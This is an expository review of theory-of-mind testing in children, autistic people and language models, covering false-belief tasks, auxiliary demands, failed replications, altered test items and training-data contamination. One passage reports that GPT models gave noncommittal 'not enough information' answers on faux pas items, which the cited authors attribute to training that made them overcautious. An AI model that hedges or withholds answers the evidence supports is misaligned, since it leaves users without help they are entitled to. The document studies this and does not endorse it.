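Matched controls help catch right answers reached without theory of mind, but wrong answers can also mislead. A child who says that Sally will look in the box may not understand that beliefs can be false, or may have forgotten where the marble started or misunderstood the question. Memory and comprehension are auxiliary demands, meaning abilities the task requires besides the one it tests.

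Psychologists have long disagreed about how much of young children's failure these demands explain. Westra (2016), in *Pragmatic Development and the False Belief Task*, describes two camps. Empiricists hold that children acquire the concept of belief at around four, when they start to pass the task. Nativists hold that younger children already have the concept but fail because the task requires more attention and self-control than they have.

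### Bloom and German's two reasons

In 2000 Bloom and German argued that psychologists should stop using the false-belief task as a test of theory of mind. Their first reason was that passing it requires other abilities too. The child has to follow two characters through a story, work out that Sally could not have seen the object being moved, and remember both its old location and its new one. The child also has to understand that the question is about where Sally *will* look, not where she *should* look.

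Control questions check only some of this. When experimenters asked the question more naturally, made the new location less conspicuous or reminded children of the original belief, three-year-olds often passed. Alison Gopnik, who thought that children's understanding of the mind changes fundamentally at about four, replied that these passes showed at best "fragile and fragmentary" understanding in some children under some conditions. Bloom and German conceded that the easier versions lowered the passing age by only six months to a year. Someone with Gopnik's view could accept this result and date the change a little earlier.

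They therefore rely more on another premise, that false beliefs are hard to reason about even for someone who understands them. Most beliefs are true, so people usually go where the thing they want is. A child has to override that expectation to answer correctly about Sally.

Three other tasks support this premise, because they require a child to set aside the present state of the world without thinking about anyone's belief. One uses an out-of-date photograph, and another asks where an object would be now if some event had not happened. In the third, the screens task, a child sees a marble go into a box, and a screen then hides the box and the basket beside it. The experimenter puts a second box and basket in front of the screen, places another marble in that box and moves it to that basket. The child then has to say where the marble behind the screen is. Three-year-olds do badly on all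 three tasks, so their failure on the Sally–Anne task can't be attributed to a specific difficulty with beliefs. Older autistic children in several studies passed the photograph and screens tasks but failed the false-belief task, and Bloom and German accepted this as evidence of such a difficulty.

Their second reason was that theory of mind involves more than understanding false beliefs. They described an experiment by Daniela O'Neill in which two-year-olds watched someone put an attractive toy on a high shelf, with a parent either present or absent. When the children later asked the parent for help, they named the toy and pointed to its place more often if the parent had not seen where it went. Children under two also join in pretend play, copy what an adult tried but failed to do, and work out which object a speaker means by a new word. If a sociable three-year-old and an older autistic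 child both fail a false belief test, concluding that neither has a theory of mind ignores most of the differences between them.

Josef Perner held a more careful version of the empiricist view that largely avoids this second objection. He granted that two- and three-year-olds understand a good deal about mental states, and claimed only that they don't yet grasp that a belief can misrepresent the world. On his view, a child who fails the task lacks that one concept but may still have a theory of mind. Bloom and German's first reason still applies to him, since he too has to show that the child fails because of the missing concept and not because of some other demand of the task.

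Bloom and German wanted to keep the task. They thought that failing it was often uninformative but passing it was informative, and that a pass by a two-year-old or a chimpanzee would be big news. Fabricius and colleagues dispute that passing is informative, because on their account four-year-olds pass by using a rule about who can see what, without understanding false beliefs. If both criticisms are right, a single false-belief score, whether high or low, is weak evidence about theory of mind.

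### How much of a score is language

Of the other abilities these tests demand, researchers have studied language most. Gernsbacher and Yergeau collected studies in which comprehension of spoken language predicted nearly half of the variance in false-belief scores, and others in which vocabulary or grammar predicted nearly three quarters. In one study, vocabulary accounted for more than three quarters of the variance in Strange Stories scores. In another, vocabulary and grammar accounted for nearly half of the variance in Eyes Test scores. Some studies of autistic and non-autistic children found that vocabulary predicted false-belief performance better than diagnosis did.

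These are high figures from individual studies. Gernsbacher and Yergeau also cite two meta-analyses, one of over 100 studies of typically developing children and one of 40 studies of autistic children. In the larger one, from 2007, Karen Milligan and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.43 between language ability and false-belief performance. Squaring that shows that language ability accounts for about 18% of the variance in performance, which is substantial but far below three quarters. The relationship weakened but did not disappear when they allowed for age.

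A correlation of any size fits more than one explanation. Children with better language may understand the story and the question better. Language may also help build the ability, since children hear about what other people think and want through conversation. Milligan and colleagues found that early language predicted later false-belief performance more strongly than the reverse. Brenda Schick and colleagues, also in 2007, tested 176 deaf children. Those whose deaf parents had signed with them from birth did as well as hearing children of the same age. Those with hearing parents, who usually learn a language later, were behind, and their language skills predicted their scores even on tasks that used few words. If poor language only made the test harder to understand, tasks with few words should have removed most of the difficulty.

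Social understanding may also affect vocabulary. The blog post *Is there really no Theory of Mind deficit in autism?*, a reply to Gernsbacher and Yergeau, points out that infants learn early words by following what other people are attending to. A child who does this less may have both a smaller vocabulary and lower theory of mind scores. In that case, a researcher who statistically removes the effect of vocabulary also removes some of the social understanding the test is meant to measure.

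The same post argues that language ability does not fully explain the difference between autistic and non-autistic people on these tests, because autistic children need a higher level of language to pass. In Francesca Happé's 1995 data, a non-autistic child had an even chance of passing with the verbal ability of an average four-year-old, while an autistic child needed that of a nine-year-old. One interpretation is that autistic people who pass are reasoning the answer out in words. Gernsbacher and Yergeau ask why people with communication impairments would rely on language more than people without them. The post replies that reasoning in words may still be the best method available to them.

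Tasks that need little language should help to settle this, but their results conflict. In 1986 Baron-Cohen and colleagues asked children to put the pictures of a story in order. Autistic children scored 1.7 standard deviations lower than others when the story depended on what a character did not know. Gernsbacher and Yergeau found four attempts to replicate this result, with a pooled difference of only 0.04. The post accepts the failed replications and suggests that the picture task was a poor measure. It cites other evidence, including a filmed version of the Strange Stories on which autistic adults scored lower in ways that verbal ability did not explain. It also relies on a 2009 study by Atsushi Senju and colleagues, in which adults with Asperger syndrome passed the spoken tests but did not look ahead to where a mistaken person would search. The 2009 study used a method developed for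 infants, which has its own problems.

### Whether easier tasks uncover hidden competence

If a test's other demands hide an ability, removing them should reveal it. Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon tried this in 2005 with fifteen-month-olds. The infants watched a woman hide a toy in one of two boxes, and the toy then moved to the other box while she could not see. The infants looked longer when she reached into the box that held the toy than when she reached into the box where she had left it. Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect, so the result suggested that these infants had expected her to act on her false belief.

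Scott and Baillargeon (2017) conclude from studies of this kind that young children can represent false beliefs but fail the traditional tasks because of limits on how much they can process. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) suggest that answering an adult's direct question about what someone will do, unlike watching a scene, might use up most of a toddler's mental resources and leave too little for thinking about the belief.

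In *False belief in infancy*, Heyes reviewed more than twenty of these experiments and argued that general processes could explain them all. On her account, infants look longer at whatever arrangement of objects, colours and movements differs most from what they have just seen and remember. An experimenter who simplifies a task by removing the question also removes much of the evidence about what the infant is thinking.

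Many of the results have also been hard to replicate. Doerrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018) gave 66 two-year-olds four kinds of task that did not ask directly about belief. They did not replicate the earlier findings on the tasks that measured where children looked in anticipation and how they communicated with a mistaken adult. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, repeated the best-known anticipatory-looking study and did not find its effect in toddlers.

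The largest attempt so far is ManyBabies 2, a collaboration of 47 laboratories that included people on both sides of the debate. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, report data from 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults. They tested whether participants' eye movements differed depending on whether a character knew where something was, which is a simpler test than one of false belief.

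Zimmer (2025) describes the design in *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*. In an animated film, one creature chases another through a forked tunnel with a box at each exit. The chased creature hides in one box and then moves to the other. In the knowledge version the chaser watches the move, and in the ignorance version it is behind a door until the move is over. The chaser then enters the tunnel. For four seconds nothing comes out, and a camera records which exit the viewer looks at. Viewers who keep track of what the chaser knows should look at the exit by the occupied box more in the knowledge version than in the ignorance version.

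Only the adults did so. The toddlers could follow the basic chase, though. In pilot studies, about 70% of their looking during the wait went to the correct exit, compared with 75% for adults, and they again looked ahead correctly in the main study's practice trials. That makes it less likely that they were simply bored or confused.

Even so, the result does not show that toddlers can't tell knowledge from ignorance. The test films were longer and busier than the practice ones, because the collaboration designed them to match a future comparison of true and false beliefs. Zimmer notes that researchers would need a simpler version, with only one hiding place, before drawing that conclusion. The two-year-olds in O'Neill's study did adjust to what a parent had missed. Moll, Ni and Stekeler (2022) offer a way to reconcile the two findings. They propose that toddlers first understand a misinformed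 person practically, by responding to someone they are dealing with, and can judge such a person's view from the outside only at preschool age. But their account depends on the interactive results being reliable, and the interactive task in Doerrenberg and colleagues' study was one of those that did not replicate.

Nativists are therefore right that extra demands make some three-year-olds fail, but they have yet to establish that infants understand false beliefs. A researcher who blames a failure on extra demands is predicting that performance will improve when those demands are removed, and that prediction can turn out to be wrong.

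### GPT-4 and the faux pas test

Language models face different auxiliary demands. A model given the Sally–Anne story has access to the whole text, and it may have no view of its own about where the marble is that it needs to suppress. But its developers have trained it to answer in certain ways, which can interfere with a test. The clearest example comes from models that are now several generations old.

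In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in April 2023 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B that autumn. They used five tests (false belief, irony, hinting, faux pas and Strange Stories). Each model took each test fifteen times, each time in a new chat containing all the test's items, so the team could treat each chat as a separate participant. They gave the same written items to 250 people, about 50 per test. They wrote new items for every test except irony, in case the models had memorised the originals.

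People and all three models scored almost perfectly on the false belief test. GPT-4 scored higher than people on irony, hinting and the Strange Stories, while LLaMA2-70B scored lower than people on all three. On faux pas, however, LLaMA2-70B scored higher than people, with a perfect score in all but one run, while GPT-4 scored well below people and GPT-3.5 got almost everything wrong.

The team scored the faux pas test on one question. In the story about the ugly curtains, it was whether the visitor knew the curtains were new. The correct answer was always no. The GPT models identified the remark as hurtful, but usually answered that the story did not give enough information. Only two of their 349 wrong answers stated that the speaker did know.

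Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. The models might be unable to infer what the speaker knew, they might infer it as one of several possibilities but be unable to rank them, or they might identify the most likely possibility but not commit to it. The team then changed the question to whether it was *more likely* that the visitor knew or did not know. GPT-4 answered every item correctly and GPT-3.5 improved greatly, which fits the third explanation. Strachan and colleagues suggest that training meant to stop the models from making things up had made them overcautious, though they could not test this on a closed model. There is a separate dispute about whether "cannot tell" was a mistake.

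The rewording also made "did not know" the right answer every time, so a model that always attributes ignorance would get full marks. The team then wrote six new stories with three endings each. In one, Jeremy has parked his new bright green sports car outside his office. His colleague Sophie arrives and says that the ugliest car she has ever seen is out front, that her alarm clock broke, or that she would love to go for a ride after work. The first remark implies that she does not know the car is his, the second implies nothing either way, and the third implies that she knows.

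Nine hundred people each read one version, and their answers changed with the remark as expected, as did GPT-4's. When the remark gave no clue, GPT-4 said it was unsure in 42 of 90 answers, compared with 28 of 303 for people. LLaMA2-70B gave much the same answers whether Sophie mentioned her alarm clock or asked for a ride. It also reported that someone had said something offensive in every story, including those in which nobody had. Its perfect score on the original test probably came from a tendency to attribute ignorance, which was always the correct answer on that test.

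One test had therefore ranked the models wrongly at both the top and the bottom. But GPT-4's correct answers to the reworded question do not prove that it reasoned about the visitor as a person would. The supplement to *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* classifies the explanations that came with those answers, and many were circular, for example that the visitor did not know the curtains were new because she made the remark without realising. The researchers also tried giving credit on the original question whenever a model mentioned the right answer as a possibility, and the scores barely rose. GPT-4 could pick the better of two explanations when offered both, but it seldom brought up the right one itself.

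People had trouble with the faux pas test too, for a reason unrelated to theory of mind. When asked whether anyone had said something they should not have, some answered no because they took the question to be about blame and thought someone who offends unknowingly has done nothing wrong. The stricter traditional scoring requires correct answers to all four questions about a story, so these people failed items they had understood.

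### Altered items, and the people who fail them

As models began to pass the standard stories, researchers altered the stories, usually by changing one detail that should change the answer, to see whether the models were relying on a familiar pattern. In Tomer Ullman's story about a transparent bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", the 2023 models that failed predicted that the character, Sam, would believe the label.

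Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, warn against reading too much into such failures, including those Ullman himself had reported. A model could fail the transparent-bag item because it does not update Sam's belief, but also because it does not connect "transparent" with what a person can see, or because the extra details make the story harder to follow. Hu and colleagues expect the problem to grow as models improve, because test-writers will need more complicated items to make them fail, with more characters, longer texts and more physical reasoning.

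They also point to a difficulty with turning scenes into text. Someone watching a scene can ignore most of it, but readers assume that a writer mentions things for a reason. Suppose the writer adds that Sam cannot smell or taste what is in the transparent bag. This is obvious and changes nothing, but a reader may take it as a hint that Sam must rely on the label alone. A detail meant to make the item harder then leads a careful reader to the wrong answer.

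Researchers had generally assumed that people would find the altered items easy. Strachan and colleagues were among the first to check, and they did so because a referee pressed them to. According to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, the referee had given GPT-4 a story in which Anna leaves her purse with Beth, who moves the concert tickets to another pocket only after Anna has come back. GPT-4 answered that Anna would check the old pocket. The referee guessed that developmental psychologists who had seen many Sally–Anne tasks might make the same mistake if they skimmed the story.

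The team took three false-belief stories and altered each in four ways. In one version, the containers were transparent. In another, the object sat on the containers instead of in them. In a third, the person moving the object first called, texted or told the owner about it. In the fourth, the story stayed almost the same, but the question was where the *mover* would look. In all, 757 people each read one story, and 152 of them read an unaltered one. Each model answered every item fifteen times, in October and November 2023.

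People passed two of the four alterations and failed the two that used transparent containers or left the objects in plain view. Like the models, they tended to answer that the owner would look in the old place. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed the same two, and also failed when the owner had been told about the move.

Strachan and colleagues noticed that people failed when the owner could learn the truth only on returning to the room. The wording may have contributed, because every version says that the owner, or in the last version both characters, "doesn't know what happened" while away. In the transparent version this is true but irrelevant, since the owner can now see the object. Much like the sentence about Sam's sense of smell, it encourages the reader to expect a mistake.

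GPT-4's failure on the version with the call or text is better evidence of a weakness in how it handles beliefs than its failures on the transparent containers, where people also went wrong. The call or text version requires no knowledge of glass or of what is visible from a doorway, only the inference that someone who hears about a move and believes it will know about it. People made that inference despite the misleading sentence, but GPT-4 did not. Hu and colleagues add that models did significantly worse than people on the altered items overall, so the items' difficulty for people doesn't explain all of the models' errors.

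### Separating the demands

Auxiliary demands can pull a model's score well below its ability to attribute beliefs. Suppose that answering the transparent-bag item correctly takes three things: following the story, knowing that people can see through transparent plastic, and working out what Sam will believe as a result. A model manages the first 90% of the time, the second 70% and the third 95%. If these are independent and the model never guesses correctly, its score is 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.95, or about 60%. Treating that score as a measure of belief attribution would underestimate the ability by about 35 percentage points.

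A second model could get the same score for the opposite reason, with good physical knowledge (95%) and poor belief attribution (70%). Researchers can distinguish the two models with control items that each leave out one demand.

| Item | What it requires | Model with weak physical knowledge | Model with weak belief attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is in the bag? | Story | 90% | 90% |
| Someone photographs the closed transparent bag. Will the popcorn show in the picture? | Story, physical knowledge | 63% | 85.5% |
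| The bag is opaque. What does Sam think is in it? | Story, belief | 85.5% | 63% |
| The bag is transparent. What does Sam think is in it? | Story, physical knowledge, belief | 60% | 60% |

Dividing the last row by the photograph row gives the rate of belief attribution, which is 95% for the first model and 70% for the second. A model that always names the real contents would pass the transparent version but fail the opaque one.

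Estimates from real data have sampling error. With 100 items of each kind, the estimate of 95% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so the true value could easily be 85%. With 1,000 of each, the standard error is about 3 points. The three steps also may not be independent. The first model's score could be as high as 70% if it fails to track the story on the same items where it misunderstands the plastic, or as low as 55% if its errors never coincide. If it guesses between two options whenever a step fails, the 60% becomes about 80%.

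A simpler method, which does not require the steps to be independent, is to ask the control questions about each story and count the belief answer only when the model answers them correctly. Baron-Cohen and colleagues planned to score their test this way in 1985. Hu and colleagues recommend that test-makers list the auxiliary demands of each task, write controls for them and measure how people do.

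Low scores on newer tests also need to be checked for other causes. Late-2025 models' low scores on CogToM's percept questions could reflect trouble taking another person's point of view or trouble with spatial reasoning. Asking the models what a camera in the person's place would photograph would help to separate the two. Claude Opus 4.7 and human adults both did much worse on CoMMET when the answer depended on a picture, so the model's drop is weak evidence that it has trouble reasoning about mental states.

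A failure is evidence against the ability when the model passes controls that make the same demands but don't involve a mental state. Older autistic children who pass the photograph and screens tasks but fail the false-belief task meet this condition, while three-year-olds who fail all of them do not. The control has to be about as hard as the item itself, or the difference may only reflect difficulty. The failure should also occur on items that people pass, and it should persist when the question is fairly reworded, which GPT-4's failure on the faux pas test did not. Errors in one direction are more informative than scattered ones. A model that gets the controls right but keeps giving answers based on what it has read and the character doesn't know is probably failing to separate its own point of view from the character's.

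How much these other demands matter depends on the purpose of the test. Hu and colleagues accept that a developer may want the hardest possible items for a product that could harm its users emotionally or physically. The 60% is the relevant figure for that developer, because a model that misunderstands a user can do the same harm whether it lacks physical knowledge or theory of mind.

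## Other ways to reach the right answer, and what a pass shows

Four of the twenty autistic children in the 1985 study passed the Sally–Anne task, and later researchers found many more autistic people who passed. In 1992 Dermot Bowler reported that adults with Asperger syndrome solved second-order false-belief problems about as well as other adults. These results were hard to reconcile with the view that all autistic people lack a theory of mind. Some researchers replied that autistic people who pass "hack out" the answers, using language or logic in place of theory of mind. Critics of AI models now similarly argue that a model can pass by taking a shortcut.

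### The "hacking out" argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Autistic people lack a theory of mind.
2. Some autistic people pass theory of mind tests.
3. Anyone who passes without a theory of mind must have used some other method.
4. Therefore, the autistic people who pass used some other method.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the first premise came largely from autistic people failing these same tests. If a failure confirms that premise and a pass shows only that someone used another method, no test score can count against the premise. Gernsbacher and Yergeau object that researchers proposed the other method only after autistic people had passed, and sometimes described it only as an unknown "strategy" or "logic".

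Researchers can test a proposed explanation of how a subject passed if it predicts something besides the pass. The standard example is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst suspected that Hans was watching for tiny movements that his questioners made when he reached the right number. If so, Hans should fail when he could not see the questioner or when the questioner did not know the answer, and he did fail under those conditions.

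People who work out the answers in words should need stronger language skills to pass. Autistic children did need them in Francesca Happé's 1995 data, which is some of the evidence for hacking. But that result has other explanations, as the debate over language showed.

A method that works on simple stories might also fail on subtler ones. In Happé's first study of the Strange Stories, autistic people who had passed the false-belief tasks often explained a character's remark by a mental state that did not fit the story. The original studies found that autistic participants scored about 1.7 standard deviations lower than others on this test. Across more than a dozen replications, Gernsbacher and Yergeau report a pooled difference of only 0.23. Their 99.9% confidence interval includes zero, but the usual 95% interval would run from about 0.08 to 0.38, which suggests a small difference rather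 than none.

In 1994, Uta Frith, Happé and a colleague looked at autistic children's everyday behaviour. If autistic children pass by a method that works only on test questions, those who pass should show little sign of theory of mind at home. As a group, the children who passed showed more of it than those who failed, but some who passed showed hardly any. Frith's team concluded that some of those who passed really understood minds, while others used a strategy to answer the test questions. This claim is narrower than the earlier one because it no longer covers all autistic people.

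Later researchers call this idea compensation. In 2019 Lucy Livingston, Happé and colleagues identified autistic adolescents who had good social skills in person despite scoring low on a theory of mind test. These adolescents had higher IQs and better planning and self-control than those with low scores and poor social skills, as one would expect if they were using effortful reasoning. They also reported more anxiety. But the test was the animated shapes, which may not require attributing mental states, so some of these adolescents may have had a good theory of mind that the test missed.

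Even if the hacking argument is right about how some people pass, it doesn't show that they lack a theory of mind. Clever Hans gave correct answers without doing arithmetic, but someone who reasons in words that Sally must think the marble is still in her basket, because she didn't see it move, has attributed a belief to her. They may do this too slowly to keep up with a conversation, which is a real difficulty, but it doesn't mean they can't do it.

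### Models and Clever Hans

*Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira, Levy and colleagues, 2023) tested 15 language models on six sets of questions about beliefs, emotions and social situations. The best model answered 96% of the questions correctly in one set, which describes moving triangles and circles as if they were people. On a set of faux pas stories, GPT-4 got every question right for only 27% of the stories, below the 30% that a model would score by always giving the most common answer.

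On their version of the shortcut argument, a model that answers by recognising a story's resemblance to the Sally–Anne scene should give the Sally–Anne answer even where the story makes it wrong. In their ChatGPT example, Natalie puts a ring in one box, and Michal, who is with her, moves it to another. Nobody leaves, yet ChatGPT answered that Natalie would look in the first box because she "did not witness" the move.

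To test this more widely, Shapira and colleagues altered a published set of false-belief stories as Ullman had suggested in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). The table shows GPT-4's scores on the unexpected-transfer stories. The last column shows again how people did on similar alterations when Strachan and colleagues tested them later that year.

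| Version of the story | GPT-4, early 2023 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Original false belief | 97.5% | Passed |
| Someone tells the owner about the move | 83.3% | Passed |
| The question is about the person who moved the object | 68.8% | Passed |
| The object sits on the containers, not in them | 0% | Failed |
| The containers are transparent | 0% | Failed |

The two zeros may reflect a shortcut, but people also failed those two alterations. If the zeros show that GPT-4 had no theory of mind, people's failures show that people have none either. The 68.8% is better evidence against GPT-4, since people had no trouble with that version. However, Strachan and colleagues found a different pattern, in which GPT-4 handled the question about the mover but failed when someone had told the owner. The transfer set had only 73 items in all, so each percentage rests on few answers.

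An older model, GPT-3's davinci-002, did better than GPT-4 on three of these versions. It scored 93.8% on the question about the mover, 71.4% when the object was on the containers and 66.7% when the containers were transparent. GPT-4 might have learned the Sally–Anne pattern more thoroughly and applied it too widely. Or davinci-002 might have been more inclined to name the object's current location, which is the right answer in all three versions.

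In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) propose testing whether a model over-applies the pattern. They argue that a model explicitly trained on false-belief tasks would probably infer false beliefs too often, for example when a container is transparent. The shortcut account predicts this error, but a shortcut isn't the only possible cause, because people made the same error without any such training.

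Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tested another explanation by making small, incremental changes to the transparent-container story. They concluded that models often failed because they did not infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise its contents. According to *Understanding Large Language Models*, spelling out such implications corrects many of the errors. A model that was only matching the Sally–Anne pattern should gain little from that help, though telling it that Sam recognises the popcorn also nearly supplies the answer.

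### Where the comparison with autistic people breaks down

In both arguments, someone passes a test, and a critic who doubts that they have the ability says they used another method. The critic needs evidence of that method beyond the doubt itself. Some writers have compared autistic people with machines directly. Gernsbacher and Yergeau quote a line that groups autistic people "together with robots and chimpanzees" as lacking a theory of mind. They also quote Baron-Cohen's description of autistic people as "biologically set apart from the rest of humanity".

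Many autistic people and researchers find this offensive because it treats a group of people as less than fully human on the basis of test results that often fail to replicate. Gernsbacher and Yergeau call the claim that autistic people lack a theory of mind harmful to society, and they note that psychologists have argued it in American courts. Autistic people also cannot effectively dispute the claim if others treat the supposed deficit as a reason to discount what they say about minds, including their own.

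The comparison is also a poor guide to interpreting the evidence. An autistic person has beliefs and desires, grew up among other people and can describe how they reach an answer. Some autistic adults say they deliberately work out what others mean and find this tiring, so the idea of compensation does not come only from outsiders. A language model can also describe its reasoning, but it has learned from many human descriptions of reasoning, and its account may not match what it computed. Its training text may also have included the answer to the Sally–Anne task and articles explaining why that answer is right. However, a researcher can reset a model, give it thousands of variants of a task and alter its internal activity to see what changes.

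For these reasons, doubts about whether a model's pass shows theory of mind don't justify the same doubts about an autistic person's pass. A shortcut found in a model is not evidence of how people solve the same item.

### Kosinski's forty tasks

The stories that Shapira and colleagues altered came from an early version of a study by Michal Kosinski. The revised version, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023), uses controls to make shortcuts less likely. It has 20 unexpected-contents tasks and 20 unexpected-transfer tasks, each with eight scenarios.

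In one task, a bag of popcorn has a label that says "chocolate". In the false-belief scenario, Sam reads the label and does not look inside. In three control scenarios, Sam's belief is true: she opens the bag and looks, the label is correct, or a cousin tells her to ignore the label and she believes him. Four more scenarios repeat these with popcorn and chocolate swapped. After each scenario, the model completes one sentence about what is in the bag and another about what Sam will tell a friend she has found. It solves the task only if all 16 completions are right.

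The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks (18 of the 20 contents tasks and 12 of the 20 transfer tasks). GPT-3.5 and the late-2022 version of GPT-3 each solved 20%, and the smaller and older models solved none. The strict scoring exaggerates the differences between the models. If errors fall at random, a model that completes 98% of the sentences correctly will solve about 75% of the tasks, and one that completes 90% correctly will solve about 20%.

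Kosinski compared GPT-4's score with that of six-year-olds. The children's figure comes from a meta-analysis of 178 studies of ordinary false-belief tasks, which did not require a child to pass eight matched scenarios to get credit, as GPT-4 had to. Because GPT-4 faced a stricter test, the comparison is weak evidence of its equivalent age.

Without the controls, GPT-3.5 and the late-2022 GPT-3 would have solved about 60% of the tasks instead of 20%. The scenario with a correct label is especially useful because Sam is right even though she hasn't seen inside. A model that assumes anyone who hasn't seen inside will be wrong would fail it.

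A model could still pass all eight scenarios by following one simple rule: name what is on the label, unless Sam has looked inside or someone has told her what is there. It could have learned this as a general principle about how people come to believe things, which would be a large part of theory of mind. Or it could have learned to react to the words "opens" and "tells" in stories about labelled containers. A transparent bag helps distinguish these possibilities, because Sam can see the contents without opening the bag or being told.

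In an earlier version of the study, Kosinski ruled out the cruder shortcut of answering from word counts alone. He shuffled the words of two of the stories 10,000 times each and gave the shuffled versions to GPT-3.5, which gave the right combination of answers for about 3% of the contents stories and 11% of the transfer stories. Guessing would have given the right combination 12.5% of the time.

### Kosinski's dilemma

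In the first version of his paper, from February 2023, Kosinski offered two interpretations. Models may have developed theory of mind as a by-product of learning language, or they may have solved the tasks by using unknown regularities in language. In the second case, he wrote, psychologists would have to re-examine the tests and the decades of research based on them, because if AI can solve the tasks without theory of mind, people might do the same.

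That question is fair. Heyes asks it about infants, and Fabricius and colleagues ask it about four-year-olds. But there are several possibilities besides accepting that models have the ability or rejecting the tests.

Ullman points out that a test can be valid for people but not for models. We interpret a child's answer using other things we know about children, who have had far less text to learn from than a model and probably work differently. He compares this with being told to "have a nice day". It is reasonable to ignore a recording that plays whenever a sensor detects someone, but rude to ignore a person who says the same words. Validity therefore depends on what we infer from a score and what kind of test-taker produced it.

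A model may also use different methods for different items. Kosinski accepts this in his later version. He writes that memory and language patterns probably explain some of the correct answers, and he considers the possibility that the model tracked the characters' mental states in others. A model may also have only part of the ability. It might keep track of who saw what in a short story but be poor at working out what people want, or at noticing that a user has misunderstood something.

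Ullman and Kosinski also disagree about how to weigh failures. Ullman argues that a few revealing failures can outweigh a high average. If a machine answers 100 easy multiplication problems correctly, such as 3 × 7, and then completely fails on 213 × 261, it averages 99% but has probably memorised the easy answers rather than learned to multiply. Kosinski replies that Ullman tested altered versions of only two of the 40 tasks, and that a few failures don't show that a model never tracks mental states. Both have a point, because the failures count against a general and reliable ability but don't show that every earlier success was a trick. People fail altered items too, and many who understand multiplication would get 213 × 261 wrong in their heads.

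This reflects a dispute about who has the burden of proof. Ullman wants researchers to start from a strong presumption that models lack theory of mind, because people readily see minds in things that have none. Pang and colleagues mention Morgan's Canon, a traditional rule in animal research that favors explanations involving simpler mental processes. They add that the rule may be unjustified, but that refusing to consider simple learning processes is also a mistake. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, object to dismissing models as "just next-token predictors" without further argument. Models are trained to predict the next word, but knowing this doesn't tell us what they compute in order to predict it well.

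### The same answers or the same computation

Hu and colleagues think much of this disagreement comes from an ambiguity in what it means to "have" theory of mind. It could mean that a model gives the same answers as people (behaviour matching), or that it reaches those answers by the same kind of process (computation matching).

They use functions to express the difference. A person observes an action, A, and infers a mental state, M, by a mental process, *f*, so that *f*(A) = M. A model given the same action infers M′ by its own process, *f*′. Behaviour matching means that M′ is the same as M, and computation matching means that *f*′ is the same as *f*.

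A program can answer multiplication problems correctly without having learned the procedure for multiplying. It could store a table of problems and their answers and look each one up. It would give the same answers as someone who can multiply for every problem in the table, but it could not answer a problem outside it.

Their second example is the mirror test, in which an experimenter puts a red mark on a child's or animal's forehead and shows them a mirror. Touching their own forehead suggests that they recognise their reflection. A robot would pass if an engineer programmed it to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detected a red dot. The engineer might then claim that either the robot recognises itself or the mirror test is invalid for people. Neither follows, because the robot passed by a method that children have no reason to use. Kosinski's dilemma has the same form, but nobody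 is known to have programmed a rule for answering belief questions into GPT-4, so its method, unlike the robot's, is an open question.

Hu and colleagues favour computation matching, but nobody knows exactly what *f* is in people. One account is that people use something like a theory of how beliefs and desires lead to actions to reason backwards from an action to the mental state behind it. Other accounts are that people imagine themselves in the other person's place, or infer the mental state more directly from visible cues. Without agreement on the human process, researchers can't check whether a model shares it.

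Tests can show whether a model's method extends to new cases as a general process would. Hu and colleagues give the example of AGENT, a test set that shows simple agents moving towards goals. A model might learn from scenes in which an agent saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of going around a pit, then have to judge scenes in which the agent goes through a hole in a barrier. The principle is the same but the scenes are different, so memorizing the earlier ones is little help.

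Requiring the human process is too strict for some purposes, though. A model could attribute mental states and use them to predict behaviour, yet work quite differently from people. Kosinski defends a similar view by imagining that each neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain is replaced with a small room, where an operator follows instructions that reproduce the neuron's behaviour exactly. No operator understands Chinese, but Kosinski argues that the whole system would, and that it would have theory of mind. This thought experiment supports the idea that a system need not be biological to have theory of mind. It doesn't show that language models have it, because the replica copies the brain's computation neuron by neuron and a language model does not.

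A more useful standard, between these two, requires that the model represent what a character believes separately from the facts, and that this representation produce its answers across many kinds of situation. The lookup table and the robot both fail it. A model's answers can be evidence that it meets this standard, but they are rarely conclusive, so some researchers have examined the models' internal workings.

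### Test items in the training data

A model may also pass because the test was in its training data, a problem researchers call contamination. The Sally–Anne and Smarties tasks appear in many textbooks and articles, so a correct answer to either in its standard wording is very weak evidence of theory of mind.

Researchers usually write new items to guard against memorised answers. A research assistant who didn't know Kosinski's hypothesis wrote the original versions of his stories in August 2021, and the models he tested were trained on text collected before September 2021. The models could hardly have memorised those stories word for word, but they could still have learned the general form, which stays the same when the names and objects change.

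Kosinski thinks some exposure is unavoidable and even necessary, because models could learn theory of mind from stories about people with mistaken beliefs, much as children partly do. Learning an ability from examples is different from storing the answers. He argues that a model would need something like theory of mind to adapt a remembered answer to his controls, but the rule about labels shows that it might need less than that.

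Shapira and colleagues looked for direct signs of contamination. One of their test sets, SocialIQa, has a second version that its makers keep secret. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did about equally well on samples from the public and secret versions. This is evidence against memorised answers, but the team called the check inconclusive because the models might have learned from similar questions. The models also tended to do better on older test sets, which have had more time to enter the training data but may also be easier.

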